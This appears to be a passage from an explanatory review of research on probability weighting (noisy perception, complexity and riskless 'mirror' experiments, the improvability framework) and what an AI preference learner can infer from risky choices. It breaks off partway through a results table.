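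Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, answered with seven new versions of the test and 697 participants. They drew pictures of the lotteries, had people practise drawing from them, cut the number of decisions to nine in six of the versions, and multiplied the prizes by up to 16. In some questions, X differed by a dollar between the two options, so there was no common prize to ignore. Scaled to the original $5 improvement, the average equalizing reduction was $4.47 when X was the worst prize, $4.34 when it was in the middle and $4.39 when it was the best. The standard error of the differences was about 3%, so a change of the size predicted for a typical inverse-S would have been obvious.

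Wakker replies that larger prizes do not motivate people if the differences between the options stay small. Only one version with real payments enlarged the improvement itself, from $5 to $20, and Wakker suspects that its results show rank dependence. In that version, the reduction was about 15% smaller when X was in the middle than when it was the best prize, a difference of roughly twice the standard error. But an inverse-S curve predicts a larger reduction with X in the middle. A pessimistic curve could produce the smaller reduction, as could chance, since this is one comparison among many.

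The experiments give good reason to doubt that an inverse-S fitted to simple lotteries will predict choices in more complicated ones. They are weaker evidence that people misperceive each probability separately, because splitting moved valuations in the opposite direction from what that explanation predicts. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* (Wakker 2024) describes Bernheim and Sprenger's main result as another form of event splitting, in which two events get a different total weight when their prizes differ than when they are the same. This result violates rank-dependent utility under either side's interpretation.

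The identification problem also arises in the argument over shortcuts. A participant who ignores X may be saving effort, or may accept the independence axiom and think that a common prize should not affect the choice. Both would give the same answers, but only the second would be expressing a principle.

### Why a simpler explanation need not be the right one

Clara and David are one case of a more general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases. The learner observes only the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation.

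Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function is compatible with every policy. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is, so even perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour does not narrow down the reward function. A learner that assumes nothing about the planner also cannot rule out a large loss, because whatever it does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

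Preferring simple explanations would not let a learner rule out all such planners, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. The person might want nothing and act this way regardless, want exactly the actions they take and always succeed, or want the reverse and always fail. Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the policy, and any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy.

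A sensible explanation also has an equally simple opposite that predicts the same behaviour. The opposite explanation reverses the sign of the reward function and assumes a planner that pursues the reverse of its goals. The buyer of the $13 ticket, for example, could want to lose money and consistently act against that goal. People dismiss this explanation because they assume that others mostly like money and are reasonably good at pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observation can supply them.

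Parts of the argument are less secure than the theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a suitably chosen language the sensible explanation would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable. They also argue only informally that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. But a learner could not exploit either gap without already knowing which explanation to favour.

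For probability weighting, the difficulty remains even after we use common sense to rule out absurd explanations. Clara and David both like money and are fairly competent. Neither description is simpler, since both contain the same u and the same w. The descriptions differ only in whether w is part of what the person wants or part of the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

### What risk-sensitive learners recover

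Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people maximize expected reward, apart from random errors. Risk-sensitive versions also estimate how people respond to uncertainty, which can improve predictions without showing whether the response comes from an attitude to risk that people endorse or from misperceived probabilities.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) tested such a learner on ten people in a driving simulator. Each driver had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. The learner used about a minute of driving per person to identify styles ranging from very cautious to risk-neutral, and it predicted the drivers' behavior better than a risk-neutral model did.

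The learner estimates what each driver considers costly, together with a coherent risk measure, a rule from finance for turning uncertain costs into a single number. One such rule averages the worst 20% of cases. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 10% chance of a crash that costs 100, and otherwise costs nothing. Crashes make up half of the worst 20% of cases, so a driver who follows this rule counts the cost as 50. A driver who cares only about average cost but believes the chance of a crash is 50% also counts it as 50.

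This holds beyond the example, because a theorem that Singh and colleagues use shows that every coherent risk measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of altered probabilities. They consider this an advantage, since one model can cover both dislike of risk and uncertainty about the odds. But a car that had to decide whether to correct the driver would need to know which of the two explained the driver's choices. Drivers in the simulator were not told how likely the lead car's moves were, so they may well have misjudged the probabilities.

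Coherent risk measures also exclude the inverse-S. One of their axioms is that the risk of two costs together can never exceed the sum of their separate risks. A person who would pay $13 for any one of the 20 tickets that jointly guarantee $100 violates this axiom, because they value the tickets at $260 separately but the full set at only $100.

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, do obtain an inverse-S, by changing how an agent values surprises. Their agent applies a utility function to the difference between an outcome and the value it expected. With the settings they use to reproduce the curve for gains, utility grows with the square of a surprise, and bad surprises count twice as much as good ones. For a choice between a better and a worse outcome, the resulting weight on the better one works out as:

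w(p) = 1 / (1 + √(2(1 − p)/p))

This gives a 5% chance a weight of 14% and a 95% chance a weight of 76%. A rare win is a large surprise, so it gets more weight than its probability. Shen and colleagues call w(p) the agent's "subjective perception of the true probability", but this calculation uses the true p throughout. The whole curve comes from the utility of surprises, which a person may or may not endorse. Their model fitted people's choices in an investment task better than a risk-neutral model did, and its estimates correlated with brain activity, but neither result shows whether people would want their choices corrected.

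*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar 2017) starts from a similar model and estimates how strongly a person reacts to gains and losses by searching for the settings that best reproduce their observed behaviour. Ratliff and Mazumdar test the method on a simple grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers responding to prices. A company that only wants to predict whether passengers will accept a fare may need nothing more. An assistant that books the ride would also have to determine whether a passenger who refuses a fare has misjudged the chance of a cheaper one.

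### Data that could break the tie

Questioning people, testing them and explaining the choice to them can help, but only with some assumption about what their answers mean, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to everything a person does, including what they say. A learner might assume that people who understand the odds and drawbacks of a choice, and then ask to change it, are better served by the change. With such modest assumptions, the competing explanations of a person's choices make different predictions.

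| Further evidence | Considered attitude | Misperceived probability | Difficulty combining probability and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one 10% chance against two 5% chances | Same | Higher for two, if the person distorts each separately | May differ either way |
| Answers to the same question asked again | Steady, except near ties | More scattered where the curve is flatter | More scattered where the curve is flatter |
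| Judgment of how likely 5% is | Accurate | Too close to the middle | Accurate |
| Price of a sure 5% of $100 (a deterministic mirror) | $5 | $5, unless the person misjudges small fractions generally | Well above $5 |
| Stated doubt about the choice | Unrelated to flatness | Greater with a flatter curve, if the person notices the imprecision | Greater with a flatter curve |
| Learning the odds by sampling outcomes | Same curve once the person knows the odds | Curve changes as perception improves | Curve changes if seeing payoffs replaces calculation |
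| Numeracy | Unrelated to flatness | Lower with a flatter curve | Lower with a flatter curve |
| Outcomes that evoke strong emotion | Curve may change with hope or dread | Same curve if emotion does not affect perception | Flatter curve if the outcome is harder to value |
| Reflection on the odds and average payouts | Person keeps the choice | Person revises it after grasping the odds | Person revises it after seeing the calculation |

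Several of these tests separate an attitude from a mistake without identifying the mistake. People with low numeracy may misperceive 5%, or perceive it correctly but be unable to combine it with $100. Asking them to judge the probability and to price a sure payment of 5% of $100 can distinguish the two. Someone who judges the probability correctly but offers $13 for the sure payment has trouble with the multiplication.

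## How could imprecise perception of probabilities produce the curve?

If people perceive probabilities imprecisely and adjust sensibly for this, the prices they put on lotteries will follow an inverse-S curve, even if they only want the highest average payout. Experiments support several predictions of this account that don't follow from a fixed attitude to risk. They leave more doubt about whether the imprecision affects the perception of the probability itself or the judgment of what the lottery is worth.

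### Shrinking a noisy signal

The simplest derivation measures probabilities by their log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). An even chance has log odds of 0, a 5% chance has −2.94 and a 95% chance has +2.94. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, assume that a stated probability produces a mental signal r, which equals the true log odds plus a random error with mean zero and variance ν². They chose this scale partly because people find it easier to tell 5% from 10% than 40% from 45%. In log odds, the first pair is 0.75 apart and the second only 0.20, so the same error makes the second pair harder to tell apart.

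The person also has a prior, meaning an expectation about which probabilities they are likely to meet. Suppose the log odds in this prior follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining expectations with evidence, then gives the best estimate of the log odds:

estimate = μ + γ(r − μ), where γ = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

The person relies on the signal when it is precise (γ close to 1), but when it is noisy (γ close to 0), the estimate stays near μ.

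Suppose γ is 0.6 and the prior centres on even odds, so that μ = 0. A 5% chance evokes an average signal of −2.94, which shrinks to −1.77. Converting this back to a probability gives 1/(1 + e^1.77), or 14.6%. In the same way, 95% becomes 85.4%. For any p, the formula is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Someone who prices lotteries at their average payout, but calculates that average from these probabilities, will pay $14.60 for a 5% chance of $100 and $85.40 for a 95% chance. The table also shows the effect of doubling the variance of the noise, which lowers γ to 0.43, and of keeping γ at 0.6 but centring the prior on a 37% chance.

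| Stated chance | γ = 0.6, prior centred on 50% | Noise variance doubled | Prior centred on 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.6% | 22.1% | 12.1% |
| 30% | 37.6% | 41.0% | 32.7% |
| 60% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 50.8% |
| 95% | 85.4% | 77.9% | 82.5% |

Shrinking the signal is a good policy for someone who can't make it more precise. A very low signal often comes from a moderately low probability and a downward error, so a person who treated every signal as accurate would make estimates that were too extreme. With γ at 0.6, shrinking reduces the squared error in log odds, averaged over all the lotteries the person expects to encounter, by 40%. But someone buying a ticket for a lottery whose chance really is 5% would want to know that their estimate is nearly three times too high.

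The last column of the table shows the effect of a lower prior, which reduces the weight at every probability. An analyst would find some pessimism in the fitted curve, but this person doesn't dislike risk and has merely come to expect low chances. So even when a curve's flatness comes from noise, a preference learner can't make the usual assumption that its height expresses an attitude.

### Doubt and difficulty

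A person with a fixed attitude to risk gives a 10% chance the same weight however hard the question is. If noise causes the curve, harder questions should flatten it. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, tested this with 500 online participants, who priced lotteries paying $15 to $25 with probabilities from 1% to 99%. After naming each price, participants stated how certain they were that the lottery's true value to them lay within 50 cents of that price, and Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty. Participants expressed some doubt about 83% of their prices. When the same lottery came up twice, they tended to change their price more if they had more doubt, though the correlation was a modest 0.27.

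Prices rose much less steeply with probability when participants expressed more doubt. With no doubt, each extra percentage point of probability raised the price by an average of 0.73% of the prize. At 50% doubt, it raised the price by only about 0.40%. The median price given without doubt showed almost no probability weighting, but the average slope of 0.73 is still below 1, so stated doubt does not account for all of the flatness.

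Some other trait could make people both doubtful and insensitive to probabilities, so Enke and Graeber also made the task harder. In one version, they replaced a figure such as 10% with a sum, (7×6/2 − 11)%. Doubt rose by 45% and the curve became flatter. In an earlier experiment with 700 participants, the computer drew the chance of winning at random from within five percentage points of the usual figure. Doubt rose by 23%, and the curve again became flatter.

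The sums are better evidence than the random range, because they leave the lottery unchanged. The random range adds a second stage of chance, which people may reasonably dislike. But ordinary lotteries don't involve sums, so the experiment shows that difficulty can flatten a curve, but not how much of the usual flatness comes from difficulty.

If a learner asks the same question several times and the answers vary, that suggests noise. Steady answers don't rule it out, though, because the signal hardly affects the answers of a person who shrinks heavily. In the formula above, the standard deviation of the estimate across repetitions is γν. With a fixed prior, this rises with the noise until γ has fallen to one half, then declines as the noise grows further.

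### Efficient coding

The prior gives a second way to test the account, since a person's expectations can change while their attitude to risk stays the same. But with a fixed amount of noise, the formula makes the odd prediction that practice with probabilities near 50% would make a person worse at telling them apart. Someone who has mostly seen such probabilities has a narrow prior, so σ² is small, γ is low, and the curve should be especially flat in the middle.

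Efficient coding, a principle from neuroscience, reverses this prediction. It holds that a mind with limited capacity represents most precisely the values it expects to meet most often. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, apply a model in which a fixed number of on–off units represent a probability. Each unit switches on with probability

θ(p) = sin²(πF(p)/2)

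where F(p) is the share of the prior at or below p. The number of units that are on forms the signal, and the person uses Bayes' rule to estimate p from it. This rule makes the signal carry roughly as much information about p as the units allow.

F rises fastest where the person expects most probabilities to fall, so neighbouring probabilities in that region produce clearly different signals. Suppose there are ten units. Half of the prior is spread evenly over all probabilities, and the other half lies between 38% and 62%. Raising the probability from 42% to 58% then increases the expected number of active units from 2.0 to 8.0. If that other half instead lies between 10% and 21% and between 79% and 90%, the same change increases the number only from 4.4 to 5.6.

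In a 2025 revision of the paper, Frydman and Jin report a test in which 750 recruits priced chances of winning $25. Each person went through thirty rounds to get used to a certain range of probabilities, then priced six test lotteries. Frydman and Jin excluded inattentive participants and people whose prices fell as the chance of winning rose, which left 532.

| Test lotteries | Rise in price per point, after practice with middling chances | Rise in price per point, after other practice |
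|---|---|---|
| 11–31% chance | 5 cents | 15 cents (low chances) |
| 38–62% chance | 30 cents | 18 cents (low and high chances) |
| 69–89% chance | 22 cents | 25 cents (high chances) |

In every range, people responded more strongly to the probabilities they had practised with. The difference in the high range was not statistically significant, but all three differences were significant in an earlier experiment that recruited 600 people. Frydman and Jin also asked participants after 15 rounds which probabilities they expected next. Participants who expected more probabilities from the range they were later tested on responded more strongly to that range, although the evidence was weak outside the low range.

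A considered attitude to risk should not change because someone has priced thirty lotteries. The results are therefore good evidence against inferring one fixed weighting function from a person's choices. They help less to explain why the curve usually has an inverse-S shape. A buyer who cared only about the average payout would pay 25 cents more for each extra percentage point of probability, so people with practice in the middle range were too sensitive there. Both groups priced an 11% chance below its average payout of $2.75, so neither overweighted it if utility is proportional to money. Frydman and Jin find overweighting of small chances when they assume a more curved utility function.

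Participants' initial expectations are also hard for the theory to explain. Before the first round, they expected middling probabilities to come up more often than extreme ones. Under efficient coding, that should make the curve steeper in the middle and flatter at the ends, the opposite of an inverse-S.

### Imprecise chances or imprecise values

Frydman and Jin kept the prize at $25 throughout, so each extra point of probability always added 25 cents to the average payout. Their participants may have become better at perceiving certain probabilities, or better at judging what such lotteries were worth. Enke and Graeber leave the source of the noise open. In their model, people have a noisy idea of the best price and mix it with an intermediate default:

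average price = λ · (best price) + (1 − λ) · default

More noise means a smaller λ. With λ at 0.8 and a default of $40, someone who cares about the average payout will price a 5% chance of $100 at $12 and a 95% chance at $84. Shrunken log odds produce similar prices, but this person may know exactly how likely a 5% chance is.

Khaw and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities by varying the prize and the probability independently. They had 28 students bid for lotteries with chances from 5% to 95% and gains or losses from $5.55 to $22.20, repeating each lottery eight times. If people calculate the average payout exactly but have only a noisy sense of the result, a 5% chance of $22.20 and a 20% chance of $5.55 should attract the same average bid, because both are worth $1.11 on average. A model of this kind fitted the bids far worse than a full model with separate noise in the probability,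 the prize and the choice of bid. Removing the noise in the probability from the full model also made the fit much worse. In both comparisons, the data favoured the full model by a factor of more than 10^150.

Larger prizes lowered bids relative to the average payout, especially when the chance of winning was small. Khaw and colleagues' explanation is that precision takes effort, so people give little attention to a prize they will probably not win, and their estimate of its size moves towards that of a typical prize. Among unlikely prizes, small ones therefore seem larger and large ones smaller. A weighting function alone cannot produce this effect, but a suitably curved utility function can, so the effect by itself is weak evidence for noisy perception. However, Khaw and colleagues' full model fit better than every version of prospect theory they tried, including versions with such a utility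 function.

The study places most of the noise at the probability, before any multiplication. But someone who knows how likely 5% is may be unsure how much a 5% chance should matter to them, and that uncertainty would enter the equations in the same place. We therefore can't use the model comparison to distinguish this person from someone who misperceives the chance. The comparison also describes the typical bids of a small group, whose members may differ from one another.

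The best evidence for a more general difficulty comes from tasks that don't involve probability. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, ran 30 main experiments with about 8,000 participants. The tasks included deciding how much work to do for a given wage, dividing training time between two racehorses, and recalling news about a company. In 28 of the experiments, people with more doubt about a decision responded less to the quantity that should have guided it. Going from no doubt to 50% doubt weakened the response by a third on average. In all eight tasks that had a correct answer, people responded too weakly.

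People usually doubted their answers least where part of the problem no longer mattered, such as at a wage of zero, and their answers changed most sharply near those points. For a lottery, chances of 0% and 100% are such points. The weighting curve may therefore be steep at its ends because the questions there are easier, even if people have no special scale for perceiving probabilities.

Reversing the question gives a sharper test. An experimenter can ask what chance of $100 would be as good as a sure $13, instead of what a 5% chance of $100 is worth. Someone who always treats 5% as 13%, whether from misperception or a considered attitude, should answer 5% if they value money in proportion to its amount. Enke and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people's answers imply the opposite curve, with small chances underweighted. A tendency to answer too close to the middle explains both results,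 because the answer is a price in one case and a probability in the other. In the 30 experiments, doubt was associated with weaker responses under both methods.

These comparisons rely on people's reports of their own doubt, and researchers disagreed in 2026 about what those reports measure. Errors in tasks without risk, such as Oprea's, don't rule out misperception either, since a person may perceive 5% just as imprecisely when it is a share of a sum of money. Most plausibly, imprecise perception contributes to the curve alongside a broader difficulty in turning quantities into decisions. How much each contributes probably depends more on the question than on the person. When Enke and colleagues used only each participant's average doubt, the weakening of the response fell from 33% to about 9%. A learner should therefore be cautious about labeling someone as insensitive from a few hard questions.

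### Disliking one's own uncertainty

People may also value an option less when they find it hard to evaluate. *Caution in the Face of Complexity* (de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 2,245 participants. In one, participants had to use evidence to judge which of two events had happened, and could bet on either for a prize of $30. However they interpreted the evidence, at least one event had to be 50% likely or more, so a bet on it should have been worth at least as much as a coin toss for $30. Participants valued the bets at $12.70 on average and the coin toss at $14.30. The discount was larger among people who had more doubt about their judgment and who, in a separate task, avoided bets with unknown odds. It disappeared when the experimenters made the task easier to understand without changing the arithmetic.

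De Clippel and colleagues found a similar effect in Enke and Graeber's data. Going from no doubt to complete doubt lowered the price of a lottery by about 27%, in addition to flattening the curve. Enke and Graeber's own estimates imply that doubt raises prices when the chance of winning is below about 37% and lowers them above that. They attribute this low crossing point to a default price of around 40% of the prize, but a default of half the prize combined with some caution would look much the same. Caution alone would lower prices at every probability, whereas Enke and colleagues found that doubt raised low responses and lowered high ones in 26 of their 30 experiments. Caution may therefore affect the height of the curve but is unlikely to explain its flatness.

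This caution is a preference, and often a sensible one, because someone who refuses offers they don't understand is harder to cheat. But it is a response to the person's own confusion, not to the lottery's risk. If a buyer offers only $40 for an even chance of $100 because the description is confusing, a learner that understands the lottery doesn't have that reason to refuse it at $45. The learner should explain the lottery and check whether the discount disappears. If the person still dislikes owning something they can't follow, that remains a reason not to buy it.

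### When correcting the curve does harm

Even if a learner has traced a curve to misperception, removing the curve can make a person's errors larger. Telling someone to stop shrinking their estimates, for example, would have this effect because the noise would remain. Doing the calculation for them would be better.

In *Second-best Probability Weighting*, Florian Herold and Nick Netzer (2023) argue that evolution may have favoured distorted probability weights as the best available remedy for another bias. In prospect theory, each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Herold and Netzer treat this as a bias that makes people undervalue a large, unlikely gain compared with a small, likely loss. Giving extra weight to the unlikely gain can offset this.

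Suppose a person really wants the highest average payout, but values a gain of x at x^0.6 and a loss of y at −y^0.6. They are offered a bet with a 5% chance of winning $100 and a 95% chance of losing $5, which gains 25 cents on average. If they perceive the probabilities accurately, the gain counts for 0.05 · 15.85 = 0.79 and the loss for 0.95 · 2.63 = 2.50, so they refuse. If they treat the chances as 14.6% and 85.4%, the gain counts for 2.31 and the loss for 2.24, so they rightly accept. With the same misperception but a $6 loss, the bet would lose money on average and they would rightly refuse. When γ is 0.6, the distortions of value and probability cancel exactly for every bet with one possible gain and one possible loss.

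They don't cancel everywhere. The same person would price a 5% chance of $100, which pays $5 on average, at $4.05 with the distorted weights and only $0.68 with accurate ones. For a 95% chance, the person's price would be $76.90 with the distorted weights and $91.80 with accurate ones, when the correct price is $95. Correcting the probabilities alone would therefore make this person's price for the likely prize more accurate and their price for the long shot much less accurate.

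The argument also depends on the curved value function being a mistake. If the person really cares less about each further dollar, there is no error for the distorted weights to compensate for. Before correcting someone's weights, a learner therefore needs to establish whether the person also endorses the curvature of their value function.

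## Do riskless comparisons, comprehension checks or stated confidence expose mistakes?

Economists have used three methods to find out whether someone's probability weighting is a mistake. They take the risk out of a lottery and see whether the weighting remains, test whether the person understands the lottery, or ask how confident the person is in their choice. The methods give conflicting results on the same kinds of choice. Each can show that particular answers are unreliable, but none has yet shown that the inverse-S weighting curve as a whole is a mistake.

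### Lotteries with the risk removed

For someone who cares only about the average payout, valuing a 90% chance of $25 takes the same multiplication as valuing a certain payment of 90% of $25. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) uses this similarity to test how much of probability weighting depends on risk. Participants see both options described as a set of 100 boxes, 90 of them containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery, the participant gets the contents of one box picked at random. In the deterministic mirror, the experimenter opens every box, adds up the money and divides by 100, so the participant gets $22.50 for certain. An attitude to risk could justify pricing the lottery at $18, but not the mirror, because the mirror involves no risk.

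In the main experiment, 184 online participants priced chances of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of gaining $25, and the same chances of losing it. They did this once for lotteries and once for mirrors, in random order. Two further tasks measured loss aversion. To set a price, participants went down a list of sure amounts that rose in $1 steps and marked where they began to prefer the sure amount.

The lottery prices followed the usual inverse-S pattern for both gains and losses, and the mirror prices followed almost the same pattern. Averaged over the tasks with a 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% chance, the distortion was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. The median participant gave the same answer for the lottery and its mirror in every task.

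People who distorted lotteries most also tended to distort mirrors most, with a correlation of 0.62. By Oprea's classification, 82% of participants showed the pattern in mirrors, and only 14% showed it in lotteries alone. The results were similar when he used only the first set of prices each person gave, so they were not due to habits carried over from one set to the other. Using four boxes instead of 100, which made the arithmetic easier, changed little. Among 113 students playing for five times the money, the pattern was weaker in both kinds of task. In that group, it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

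Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake caused by complexity, meaning the effort it takes to value something that comes in many parts. He suspects that people find it tiresome to set the problem up properly, so they settle for a rough figure. In both lotteries and mirrors, the pattern was stronger among people who answered quickly, gave different prices for the same item, or admitted to being imprecise. He allows that attitudes to risk may exist but concludes that lottery prices are a poor guide to them. If he is right, a person who offers $13 for a 5% chance of $100 might offer about as much for a sure $5 described in equally many parts.

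### Did participants know that the mirrors had no risk?

Participants who mistook a mirror for a lottery would price the two alike, so matching prices would not be evidence about complexity. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu raised this objection in a 2025 reanalysis of the data. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one error on questions about how the lotteries and mirrors paid. Among the other 25%, the median price of each mirror was its true value, while the median lottery prices still followed prospect theory.

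The prices also suggested confusion. About 21% of participants valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. Among those who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% did. In earlier experiments by other researchers, the figure was only about 3%.

Careless answers can produce an inverse-S curve without any probability weighting. Suppose 80% of people price every lottery at its average payout and the other 20% pick a price at random between $0 and $25. The random prices average $12.50, so the mean price of a 10% chance of $25 is 0.8 · $2.50 + 0.2 · $12.50 = $4.50, which is 18% of the prize. The mean price of a 90% chance is $20.50, or 82% of the prize. These means lie on an inverse-S curve, but the median prices, $2.50 and $22.50, equal the average payouts.

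The choice between means and medians therefore became central to the dispute. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, showed that participants without comprehension errors still mispriced every type of mirror in the usual direction on average. Their lottery and mirror distortions were also about as strongly correlated as in the full sample. He argues that the median hides these errors because it happens to fall among the people who priced the mirrors correctly. About 75% of the prices that differed from the average payout did so in the direction that prospect theory predicts.

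That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who picks a price at random between $0 and $25 will err in the predicted direction 90% of the time for a 10% or 90% chance, and 75% of the time for a 25% or 75% chance, so the lopsided errors can't distinguish a systematic shortcut from random answers. The correlation can't either, since people who answer carelessly in one task probably answer carelessly in the other. Oprea counts low effort as one of the effects of complexity, so he can accept either explanation. But the distinction matters for preference learning, because a habitual shortcut would probably also affect how a person priced a ticket they cared about, whereas random answers in a tedious experiment reveal little about that price.

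Oprea also doubts that the comprehension errors reflect lasting confusion. The questions were meant to teach the payment rules, and participants had to correct each wrong answer before continuing. Error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last. People who made more of these errors showed stronger distortions in both lotteries and mirrors. A general lack of effort would explain both, but mistaking mirrors for lotteries would not explain the stronger distortions in lotteries.

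Plain choices avoid part of this problem, because random answers pull the results towards an even split instead of an inverse-S. Data Colada describes an experiment of this kind by Wu, in which people gambled more on unlikely gains than on likely ones when the options were real lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. Even with lotteries, only about half chose a 10% chance of a prize over getting its average payout for certain. However, Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries. The two experiments may disagree because their instructions differed in clarity.

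### Would a shared cause count against probability weighting?

Wakker accepts that people can make the same errors with and without risk, but he argues that complexity should not replace probability weighting as an explanation. Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory partly on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, and they expected the same principles to apply to riskless judgments. If a riskless mirror produces the same curve as a lottery, that supports their account of where the curve comes from. Complexity then helps explain the probability weights, which still describe people's choices.

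Part of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. Oprea uses it for the ranking that matters to a person's welfare. Economists more often use it for whatever a person's choices reveal, including mistakes. Wakker thinks many readers missed this difference and wrongly concluded that the mirrors had refuted prospect theory.

The two economists agree that probability weighting is not a good guide to what people really want, which is the point that matters most to a preference learner. Wakker points to his 2001 work with Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto, which used prospect theory to remove distortions from people's choices and estimate their underlying tastes. A learner could do the same, but only after establishing that the weighting is a distortion. If someone endorses their pessimism, the method would remove something they want to keep.

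### Three ways for a choice to go wrong

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared mirrors with comprehension checks and stated confidence as ways to identify improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. A choice is improvable if a planner who had the same information as the person, fully knew the person's aims and could pursue them perfectly would have chosen differently. An improvable choice can still be sensible, because the effort saved by a shortcut may outweigh the loss from a worse choice.

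In their framework, the best choice is the option x, from the available set X, that maximizes

u(F(· | x, I))

Here F gives the true probabilities of the consequences of choosing x, given the information I, and u ranks these sets of probabilities by what the person cares about. The framework allows for three kinds of failure:

- **Characterization failure:** the person overlooks options, or has the wrong probabilities or consequences in mind.
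- **Judgment failure:** the person pursues the wrong aims, ranking the consequences by some v instead of u.
- **Optimization failure:** the person understands the options and has the right aims, but doesn't find or choose the best option.

Because u applies to all the probabilities at once, it can include a weighting function. So Clara may not be making a mistake when she knows that a chance is 5% and deliberately gives it a weight of 13%. David believes that the same chance is 13%, which is a characterization failure. Someone who knows the odds and what they want, but can't turn this into a price, has an optimization failure.

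Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove a judgment failure. Suppose a critic thinks that people who consume a lot of sugary drinks care too little about their health. The critic might show that they ignore or underestimate the risks, but these would be characterization failures, not judgment failures. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further facts could correct them. By the same reasoning, a learner could not show that a person's probability weighting is a mistake if they keep it after understanding the odds and what they lose by it.

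They also consider false alarms worse than missed mistakes. A test that misses many mistakes can still be useful because a learner can combine it with other tests, but a test that wrongly rejects sound choices gives the learner a reason to overrule people who knew what they were doing.

### One experiment, three verdicts

The main experiment had 999 participants. In each basic task, they chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30, with the sure amount set $1 above or below the lottery's average payout. For example, an 80% chance of $30 was paired with a sure $23 or $25. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take the sure amount half the time, so taking it more often indicates risk aversion. Risk aversion over such small stakes is surprising under expected utility.

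Other tasks cut both chances to a fifth, so that people chose, for example, between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. The common-ratio effect occurs if fewer people choose the safer option after this change. The experiment also included riskless versions of all these tasks, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount but participants had to work out that amount from a formula.

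For the comprehension check, participants filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and the prize it carried. One group did this before each choice, and another did it after making all their choices. Everyone also rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The table below gives the results for each method. Its first two rows come from the group that did the check before choosing, and the rest come from the other group.

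| Method | Choices | Safer option taken | Common-ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | Table correct | 75% | 15 points |
| Comprehension check | Table incorrect | 67% | 8 points |
| Stated confidence | 50 or higher | 78% | 19 points |
| Stated confidence | Below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Riskless comparison | Lotteries | 76% | 17 points |
| Riskless comparison | Riskless versions | 64% | 14 points |

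Both patterns were stronger among people who described the lotteries correctly, so the comprehension check gives no reason to call either one a mistake. Stated confidence suggests that people make a mistake when they don't show the patterns, because the patterns disappeared or reversed in choices that people doubted. The riskless comparison suggests that the patterns themselves are mistakes, because people showed both even when there was no risk to avoid. A learner that relied on stated confidence would give less weight to the choices of people who gamble, while one that relied on riskless comparisons would correct the choices of people who play safe.

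### What the comprehension check missed

The riskless tasks have a correct answer, so they show how many mistakes a comprehension check can catch. Participants who filled in the table before choosing took the smaller payment in 11% of these tasks. An incorrect table is a good warning sign of a mistaken choice, since participants chose correctly 65% of the time after an incorrect table and 97% of the time after a correct one.

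But in about a quarter of the wrong choices, people had worked out both payments correctly in the table and still took the smaller one. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that some of them didn't trust their arithmetic. When only one option needed a calculation, people chose the other option in 68% of these mistakes.

People can make more kinds of mistakes with a lottery than with two fixed sums, so the check probably misses more mistakes in lottery choices. Rough evidence comes from 1,614 cases in which someone saw both versions of the same risky task. In 6%, the person took the lottery when the safer option paid more and rejected it when the safer option paid less. The tables flagged only a quarter of these reversals, though some may reflect near-indifference rather than error.

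The tables are also a limited check on probability weighting, because participants could fill them in by reading numbers off the screen or counting tickets. Their answers can reveal a misread lottery, but not the imprecise perception that models of cognitive noise describe.

### Making the absence of risk obvious

Bernheim and colleagues then examined why people treated the riskless tasks like lotteries. They reminded people in several ways that there was no risk, which should not have helped much if the cause was a real difficulty in combining numbers. Someone who made no mistakes in the riskless tasks would score 50%, zero and zero in the table below.

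| Version of the riskless tasks | "Safer" option taken | Common-ratio effect | Wrong choices |
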